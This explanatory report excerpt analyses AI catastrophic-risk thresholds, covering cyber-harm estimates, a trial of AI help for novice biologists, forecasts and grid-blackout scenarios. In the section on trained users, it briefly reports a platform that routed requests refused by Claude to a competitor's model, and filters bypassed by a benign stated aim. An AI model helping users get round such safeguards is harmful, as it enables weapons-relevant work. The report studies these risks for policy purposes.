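The estimates come from panels of experts, supplemented by language models that imitate experts. A computer picks a random value from the plausible range for each quantity, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible risks, which shows how uncertain the answer is. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reaching high confidence in the overall result is difficult.

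*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that some researchers build scenarios and others quantify risks, often separately. Much of the work on scenarios has gone into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. A safety case can describe an attack in detail without stating how likely it is.

Koessler and colleagues saw the same gap in company policies in 2024. Companies mostly asked whether a model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm, and did not estimate how likely this was. That can make a threshold too strict, because attackers might not have access to the model, or society might have improved its defences. Koessler and colleagues still thought risk estimates were too unreliable to determine decisions mechanically. They recommended that companies use the estimates to help set capability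 thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

### A worked example for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied this approach to cyberattacks in July 2026. They wanted a common minimum threshold, so that outsiders could compare companies' policies, and they began with a simple formula for the harm that one kind of attack causes in a year:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

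The estimate of the harm AI adds is the difference between the harm with and without AI, summed across ten kinds of attack and multiplied by an exposure factor. This factor represents how much easier or harder it is for attackers to use the model under different forms of release.

One of the ten is an attack in which criminals take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. Anterola and colleagues assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assumed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 5,000 extra attempts, of which 60% would succeed, adding $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten runs.

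This calculation covers only the extra attempts. If the existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. That second reading nearly triples the result for this kind of attack.

Across all ten kinds, the added harm came to $67.9 billion a year for a hosted model that anyone can use. The table shows how this total changed with the form of release.

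| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Hosted, open to the public | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Hosted, for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Used only inside the company | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

These factors are guesses. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and warn against using them for release decisions without independent checks. They gave open weights a higher factor because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Those are good reasons for a factor above 1, but they would justify 1.1 or 10 just as well as 2.

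The factor for open weights is also the same for every type of attacker, from a small-time fraudster to a hostile state, which seems unrealistic. A well-funded group could gain a great deal from having a large model's weights, but a fraudster who can't afford the hardware to run the model may gain little. The $135.8 billion is the figure for a public hosted model multiplied by two, so it isn't evidence that open release doubles the harm.

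The calculation also does not measure marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that from other models attackers can already use. It instead compares a world with the model to one without AI.

### How much weight the cyber figures can bear

The whole calculation starts from the $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime costs. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to this total. The estimate has a wide range, so even if every other assumption is right, the added harm from a public hosted model could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

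About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, simple malware and other attacks that require relatively little skill, so the total depends little on how good the model is at difficult attacks. The formula still gives $49.9 billion a year for a model that never completes the simulated network attack. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to both models, and the figure would do little to distinguish a frontier model from a much weaker one.

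The $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, but the calculation adds up a year of incidents, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues say they use the figure only as a rough reference.

They also left out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. When they assumed that defensive AI cancels 75% of the added harm from the less skilled attacks, the total fell to $30.7 billion, still far above $1 billion. They concluded that public access to such a model exceeds the limit under any plausible estimate of cybercrime costs. That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because they varied the cost of cybercrime and the effect of defences but not their guesses about how many attacks AI adds.

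As another check, Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of a network attack by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, using figures mainly from an earlier study. The result was 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated attack, and they left the gap as an open question. Using the lower rate for both kinds of attack that rely on the 60% would cut the total only to about $52 billion, again because simpler attacks account for most of it.

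The proposed capability threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, though the harm calculation helps explain why the capability matters. A company would have to add safeguards once its model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed limit on computing effort. This point was chosen because no model had completed the attack before 2026.

The rule also has a statistical flaw. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold, Anterola and colleagues required the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates compatible with the test results, to be above zero. But with the method they chose, even one success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which would trigger the threshold.

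### Why there is no figure for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological attacks, but decided that they had too little evidence to estimate a number. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against records of break-ins and losses. There are very few biological attacks to study, and they differ widely in who carried them out and how. Nobody has a reliable figure for the number of sophisticated attempts, their chance of success or the number of people they would kill.

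Experts can estimate these quantities, and careful methods can make their estimates more consistent, but there is no record of successful attacks to check them against. Anterola and colleagues also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network attack. It would have to cover the whole process, leave room for better models to score higher, and be independently confirmed. No existing test meets all three conditions.

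The formula is still useful for thinking about which kinds of help matter. To succeed, an attacker must get through every stage from planning to release, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. In an invented case with six stages, three depend mainly on information, and each has a 50% chance of success. The other three depend on practical skill, and each has a 10% chance. The overall chance is 1 in 8,000.

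If an AI model made the three information stages certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise eightfold, to 1 in 1,000, and so would the expected deaths. The chance could not rise further until something made the practical stages easier. This is the usual argument for why a chatbot's knowledge adds only limited danger, but the eightfold increase makes it weaker than it seems.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a future threshold should count only the help a model gives at the practical stages. They argue that models already score as high as tests of the information stages can measure, and that further gains at those stages would not change the overall chance of a successful attack. This is reasonable if older models and the internet already give attackers all the information they need. Otherwise, the threshold would leave out an increase in risk. Anterola and colleagues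 also warn that automated laboratories and specialised biological software could make the practical stages easier, which would remove much of the protection those stages now provide.

So the method works least well for biological attacks, the danger people most often associate with mass death. A company can't currently start from a threshold of 10,000 deaths and calculate how much biological knowledge its model should be allowed to have.

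### Arbitrary lines and thresholds that outsiders can't check

One objection is that any cut-off is arbitrary, since an attack that kills 9,900 people is hardly better than one that kills 10,000, and nobody can estimate small probabilities precisely enough to defend an exact limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that estimates for rare disasters may give a broad range instead of an exact figure. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. In the invented case above, the government could require safeguards at a rise of half a percentage point, in case the true limit is lower than it thinks.

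A margin of safety will delay some harmless models, and its appropriate size depends on the same uncertain estimates. But a company without a threshold still has to decide whether to release the model. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance at least stops a company from deciding after it sees the results that the risk was acceptable all along. They concede that a limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

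The Berkeley researchers share the worry that a focus on catastrophic misuse draws attention away from other harms, so their definition of intolerable risk includes large-scale discrimination and the erosion of democracy. A death count can't capture these harms, but the definition also covers "an unwelcome alteration of values", which would be much harder to test for than a model's ability to help with a weapon.

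Capability thresholds are difficult to check even for narrower dangers. Companies often rely on private tests, and Anthropic's policy from April 2026 doesn't specify in advance which results would show that a model has crossed its biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic said that month that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also said that the literal wording didn't match the risks it had in mind well, and that it would probably revise the wording.

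Different policies can also lead to different outcomes for similar models. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" risk for cyberattacks, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but crossed no cyber threshold because the company's policy didn't contain one. A shared test would have put both models over the same threshold, but no regulator could yet enforce one, since SB 53 penalises companies only for breaking their own frameworks.

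SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the companies overall scores from 8% to 34%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. None of them sets a limit that combines severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

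SaferAI assessed the companies' written commitments, so the low scores don't prove that the companies manage risk badly. A company might be more careful in practice, or less. The reviewers also describe their standard as aspirational, and they used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Rankings also differ between reviews. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%.

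SaferAI is not neutral either. It helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Three of the six reviewers also worked on the risk-modelling method, so their criteria favour companies that quantify risk as they recommend. Still, anyone can read the policies and confirm that the probabilities are missing.

The reviewers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every point would score 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis, which includes setting limits and linking them to tests. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by copying other industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The gaps in Anterola and colleagues' calculation support that explanation.

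Some policies also tie the limit to what competitors do. Meta's limit applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and Anthropic's earlier policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Each company can then argue that it adds little risk, while the total risk grows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed limits could disadvantage careful companies if their rivals ignore the limits.

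When a model crosses a threshold, the result is rarely automatic. Most of the policies SaferAI reviewed use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and under the Anthropic policy SaferAI reviewed, the chief executive and another senior official make the final decision.

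## Could AI help someone carry out a biological attack that kills thousands?

The best experiment so far suggests that AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners little help with the kind of laboratory work an attacker would need. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and newer models seem to give better advice. There is less evidence about how much AI helps people with scientific training, and much of it comes from one AI company's account of how customers used its models.

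### Why biology worries people most

A bomb or a cloud of gas harms the people near it, but an infection that passes from person to person can also kill people far away, months later. Suppose an attacker infects ten people, each infected person passes the disease to two others, and 1% of those infected die. After ten rounds of infection, about 20,000 people have caught it and 200 have died. Six rounds later, with no further action by the attacker, about 13,000 have died.

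In a real outbreak, immunity, vaccines and people staying at home would slow the spread. If each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, the outbreak dies out. Some agents that could serve as weapons don't spread between people, so an attack with one would have limited reach, much like a chemical attack.

Past attacks have been far smaller than the ones people fear. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, while The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports 13 deaths and thousands of injuries. By Transformer's count, the casualties would cross California's threshold but not xAI's, which counts only deaths. The deadliest biological attack in modern US history killed five people in 2001, using letters containing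 anthrax.

The Covid-19 pandemic, which was not an attack, showed that a disease can kill millions of people when it spreads worldwide. No modern terrorist has come close to causing a pandemic, so fears of biological attacks are based mostly on the harm a pandemic can do.

Those fears are common among people who build AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its writers ask in private names a killer pathogen as the greatest worry, although they add that this "isn't a likely scenario". In a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). A risk can rise meaningfully and still be small, so these answers are weak evidence of how likely an attack is.

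### Where information is the obstacle

Information from a model helps an attacker only at the stages where a lack of knowledge is holding them back. The table describes the stages in general terms.

| Stage | What usually gets in the way | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to attack | Very few people want to kill at random | Probably little, unless an easier path tempts more people |
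| Planning | Scattered, technical information | A good deal, by gathering and explaining it |
| Getting materials and a place to work | Money, suppliers' checks and the law | Advice, but not the materials themselves |
| Laboratory work | Knowledge, practice and judgement | Instructions and help when something fails |
| Release | Planning and technical skill | Uncertain, because most tests don't cover it |

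Early sceptics argued that chatbots could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, told Transformer that getting a full answer to one typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. He is right that a full answer saves an attacker effort, but it changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have given up or made mistakes.

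The Tokyo attack shows that information can matter even after a group has made its weapon. David Manheim, a researcher quoted by Transformer, said that Aum Shinrikyo never worked out where and how to release the sarin. Had the cult's original plan succeeded, the attack could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands. A better plan alone might have raised the death toll. Götting said that researchers understand this operational side less well than pathogen design and production, which most tests focus on.

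Scientists also use specialised AI tools that predict the shape of proteins or design new ones. These tools matter most to someone who wants to create something new, but are hard for outsiders to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to interpret the results of a well-known one. An AI agent could run such tools for the user and explain the output in plain language. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with these tools may create abilities that testers miss when they examine each separately.

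Experts disagree about how capable AI design tools are. Scientists have used AI to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not humans, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US think tank. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position. It argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses but can't invent a human virus from scratch, and that nobody can manufacture one without vital supplies. Some biologists with experience of AI and virus design, such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, are more dismissive of the danger.

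### Expert-level scores on virology tests

Much of the concern about chatbots comes from their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

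The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a newer model, among the highest scorers, based on the 107 questions that don't require images. According to the report, the test measures relevant knowledge but not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

An expert-level score also doesn't mean that a beginner gets expert-level help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details to mention or what to ask next, and may not recognise a wrong answer. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far results like these are from an estimate of real-world risk.

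Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that researchers can't test a biological attack from end to end, because they can't let a person build a bioweapon. They can only use safer tasks that require similar skills.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

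The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial tested the models' abilities rather than their safeguards.

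The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory. Nobody gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

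Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. On the main measure, the results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others.

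Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI. The model gave an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

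Other details suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further through the work, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. But heavy users of the models did no better at this task than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI users also lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

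Roughly one in fifteen beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI, so inexperience is not an absolute barrier. However, the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and participants didn't have to hide from the police. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that a participant could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project alone.

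The trial may also underestimate what AI can do. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, couldn't use them outside the sessions, and often struggled to get correct answers. The researchers say their figures are not a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders and had a seat on the advisory board. But the main measure was chosen early and the judging was blind, so it is hard to see how the forum could have biased the result.

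### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a better chatbot won't remove it. But if the models gave bad advice in 2025, the barrier may already be falling.

To find out, researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task in which the participants had to choose materials and a method before any practical work, a choice that a good model should be able to help with. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of practical skill.

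But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the practical step from 21% to as high as 41%. Models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

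This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because people who worked out the right choice in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 who got everything right on paper still failed because they lacked practical skill.

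SecureBio has also challenged the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic laboratory skills, which a person can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and point out that universities and even school competitions teach these to many people.

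The trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But basic skills did not get most participants through the whole sequence, even with a laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim that a dangerous project would require only basic skills, since nobody can responsibly publish the evidence for it.

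A larger trial with current models would resolve more of the uncertainty than further argument about the old trial. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part in 2025, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest such a trial could find more uplift, but they compared the models' advice, not the success of people who followed it.

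### What forecasters expect

Anterola and colleagues decided that they had too little evidence to estimate a figure for biological attacks. Williams, Righetti and colleagues instead asked experts for their best guesses in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

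The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the yearly chance stayed the same for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower estimate and about 14% at the higher one.

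Most participants thought AI would not reach that level on the test until after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk is already 1.5% a year. But the experts were guessing how a test score relates to deaths, with no past cases to learn from. The phrase "human-caused" also doesn't obviously exclude a laboratory accident.

The trial then partly tested their reasoning. Its participants had access to o3 and some newer models, yet only about 5% completed the core tasks. In a separate survey conducted before the results were known, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would succeed. So forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests and overestimated how much those models would help beginners.

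If the baseline risk of 0.3% came entirely from beginners, and AI made each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise to about 0.43%. With the highest value in the trial's interval, 2.62, it would rise to about 0.8%, roughly half of what the experts predicted. AI could raise the risk further by encouraging more attempts, helping at stages the trial left out, or helping people who already have training.

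*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses a simple model based on historical cases and expert estimates. The model assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a complex pathogen by 10 percentage points and also enables them to plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. An abstract of the report on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths.

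Both versions depend on a very large death toll. An increase of 0.85 percentage points produces 12,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people. The abstract's figures imply 2 million. So a reader who thinks such an attack would more likely kill 20,000 people should divide the expected deaths by about 70, or by about 100 when using the abstract's figures, even if the probabilities are right.

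The trial can't confirm or rule out the model's starting assumption. A slightly smaller share of people completed the core tasks with AI, but the statistical uncertainty was wide enough that AI could have raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

There is less evidence about attacks that kill thousands than about those that kill hundreds of thousands. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, in an earlier forecasting tournament, specialists in biological risk expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Forecasts about the largest epidemics can therefore be a poor guide to smaller attacks.

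### Help for people who already have training

An AI model could be far more useful to a trained biologist than to a beginner, because the biologist can spot a wrong answer, ask better questions and do the practical work. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. One of the company's risk reports treats the production of novel chemical or biological weapons as a separate threat from helping beginners with known weapons, which has concerned the company for longer.

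When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction. It called this a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. Tests still showed that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, Anthropic said it could not give the same assurance about its current models because the evidence was no longer certain. It did not say the models had reached that level, but the uncertainty led it to restrict access to a wide range of biological research questions.

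Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) expresses this doubt and describes five cases of possible biological misuse of Claude. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, their countries and most technical details.

In one case, a user asked Claude for help with a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, and the company later linked it to a platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters had confined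 this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

The filters did not stop everything. In roughly an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system, because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. The two remaining cases involved toxins and venoms, and most of that work also went ahead. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to judge the intentions of an expert working on a possible painkiller.

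Anthropic took the cases as evidence of scientists linked to hostile states evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". A review of 30 days of activity associated with such states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check the company's judgement. It also recommends access to advanced biology for vetted users, a remedy that a company selling hosted models is well placed to provide. Still, the cases show that a user's request may reveal little about its purpose, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon and some of the researchers may not know what their results are for.

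The five cases also show a different kind of uplift from the one in the laboratory trial. Writing a grant application in an hour frees a virologist's time for other work, though it doesn't give them a new ability. If a laboratory already has the skills and materials to do something dangerous, speed could matter more than instructions. Nobody knows how much speed matters, because the five cases have no comparison group of similar scientists working without AI.

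### Few people want to kill thousands

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and hardly any of the recipients carry out attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. A contagious disease is also a poor weapon for most political aims, because it can kill the attacker's own supporters.

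Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this protection depends on skill and malice rarely occurring in the same person. If AI supplies the skill, the number of possible attackers grows from a few malicious experts to everyone who is malicious. That would require AI to supply all of the necessary skill, however, and the trial shows that models from mid-2025 could not. It is also unclear how many violent people would choose a slow, technical project with a high chance of failure instead of a gun.

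There is some evidence that terrorists use whatever AI tools they can get. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants had used several leading chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering, including the design of explosives, though this is far from biology. There is no known comparable case of an AI agent acting on its own. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a bioweapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen.

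People who worry about biological attacks often point out that a single success would be enough. This doesn't make an attack more likely, but it means even a small probability can justify expensive precautions. It also means that, in an experiment, the most capable one in a hundred beginners matters much more than the average one. In the 2025 trial, the nine people who completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, came closest to what an attacker would need. Nine people are too few to show whether AI makes such people more common.

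David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told The Irish Times that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology, but that they and policymakers are unprepared for the threats.

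## Could an AI-assisted cyberattack kill thousands?

A cyberattack could kill thousands of people if it cut off an essential service, such as electricity or clean water, over a large area for long enough. No known cyberattack has come close to killing that many. AI models have become much better at breaking into computers since 2025, and the most capable can take over small simulated networks by themselves, but causing a blackout on that scale would require far more than that. Large financial losses are much more likely, and ordinary cybercrime already causes them.

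### From a computer failure to a death

A cyberattack kills someone only if the computers it disables support something vital and nothing else can take their place in time. Suppose criminals attack a hospital with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Doctors may lose access to test results, and ambulances may have to take stroke patients to a more distant hospital. Most patients will survive, because staff can work on paper and other hospitals can help. Any deaths are hard to count, since some of the patients would have died anyway.

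A regional power failure is more dangerous because it also disrupts the services that would help people. Hospitals have backup generators, but these need fuel, which is harder to deliver when pumps and traffic lights stop working. Water treatment and home heating also depend on electricity. The number of deaths therefore depends much more on how many people an attack affects, and for how long, than on how sophisticated it is.

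Past attacks have mostly caused economic damage. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* gives several examples. A ransomware attack led the US company Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel lines and pay a $4.4 million ransom. Russian attacks damaged equipment on Ukraine's power grid. The most expensive of these was NotPetya, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that caused more than $10 billion in damage. It brought the shipping company Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, to a halt for a week.

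*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, but quoted a senior energy official who said the threat was "escalating and intensifying". Later that year, *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for several days. It called this the most successful known attack of its kind, but said that the plant was fairly minor and the attack did little damage. If that account is right, it illustrates why closing one plant is usually not enough to cause a blackout, since a grid can usually draw on others.

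### How large would the blackout have to be?

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

GovAI defines its scenario in terms of money, but the scenario also gives a sense of what 10,000 deaths would require. If 100 million people lost power, one in every 10,000 of them would have to die. The worst attack on record was about a ten-thousandth of the size of GovAI's scenario, equivalent to a town of 70,000 people losing power for a day. At the same number of deaths per person per day without power, that attack would have killed one person.

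A blackout would probably kill more people per day the longer it lasted, especially in very cold or hot weather. Few people would die on the first day, while generators still had fuel and homes were still warm. A two-week blackout affecting 50 million people could therefore kill more than a one-week blackout affecting 100 million.

GovAI considered two ways an attack could reach this scale. Attackers might physically damage critical equipment, or set off a chain of failures and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical obstacle in either case. The main constraint seems to be the ability to carry out such a large and complicated operation.

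This finding is partly reassuring, because a group would need much more than a model that is good at finding software flaws. But a shortage of skilled people is one of the limits on large operations, and AI agents could do some of the skilled work. A company that tests its model for one dangerous skill at a time might miss this kind of help.

### Why the financial thresholds are easier to reach

NotPetya caused at least $10 billion in damage, ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. xAI's policy pairs $1 billion in damage with 100 deaths, and at that ratio $10 billion is equivalent to 1,000 deaths. But a worm that destroys data can stop a shipping company for a week without endangering many lives.

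Blackouts are different because they are both expensive and dangerous. GovAI's figures imply that a week-long blackout costs about $1,000 per person without power. If the cost per person is the same for smaller and larger blackouts, we can calculate how deadly a blackout would have to be to reach the financial and casualty thresholds at the same time.

| Definition | People without power for a week at the financial threshold | Share who would have to die to reach the death threshold too |
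|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| xAI's policy | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shevlane and colleagues, read as 20,000 deaths and $200 billion | 200 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The Delphi survey of AI experts | 100 million | 1 in 100 |

If a smaller share died, the blackout would reach the financial threshold first. Under the Delphi survey's thresholds, this would almost certainly happen, because a week without power is very unlikely to kill one person in 100. California's thresholds are closer together. SB 53 also counts only property damage or property loss, so much of the business lost in a blackout might not qualify.

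The financial thresholds look even lower next to the cost of ordinary cybercrime, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues started from this estimate. An earlier summary, GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, divides the total into about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence.

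If cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage a year, AI would have to increase it by 20% to add $100 billion, 2% to add $10 billion and 0.2% to add $1 billion. An extra $100 billion would double the lowest total in the range but add only 10% to the highest. Nobody could detect a $1 billion rise in a total this uncertain, so a $1 billion threshold couldn't be checked against yearly damage, though a company might be able to verify the cost of a single large attack.

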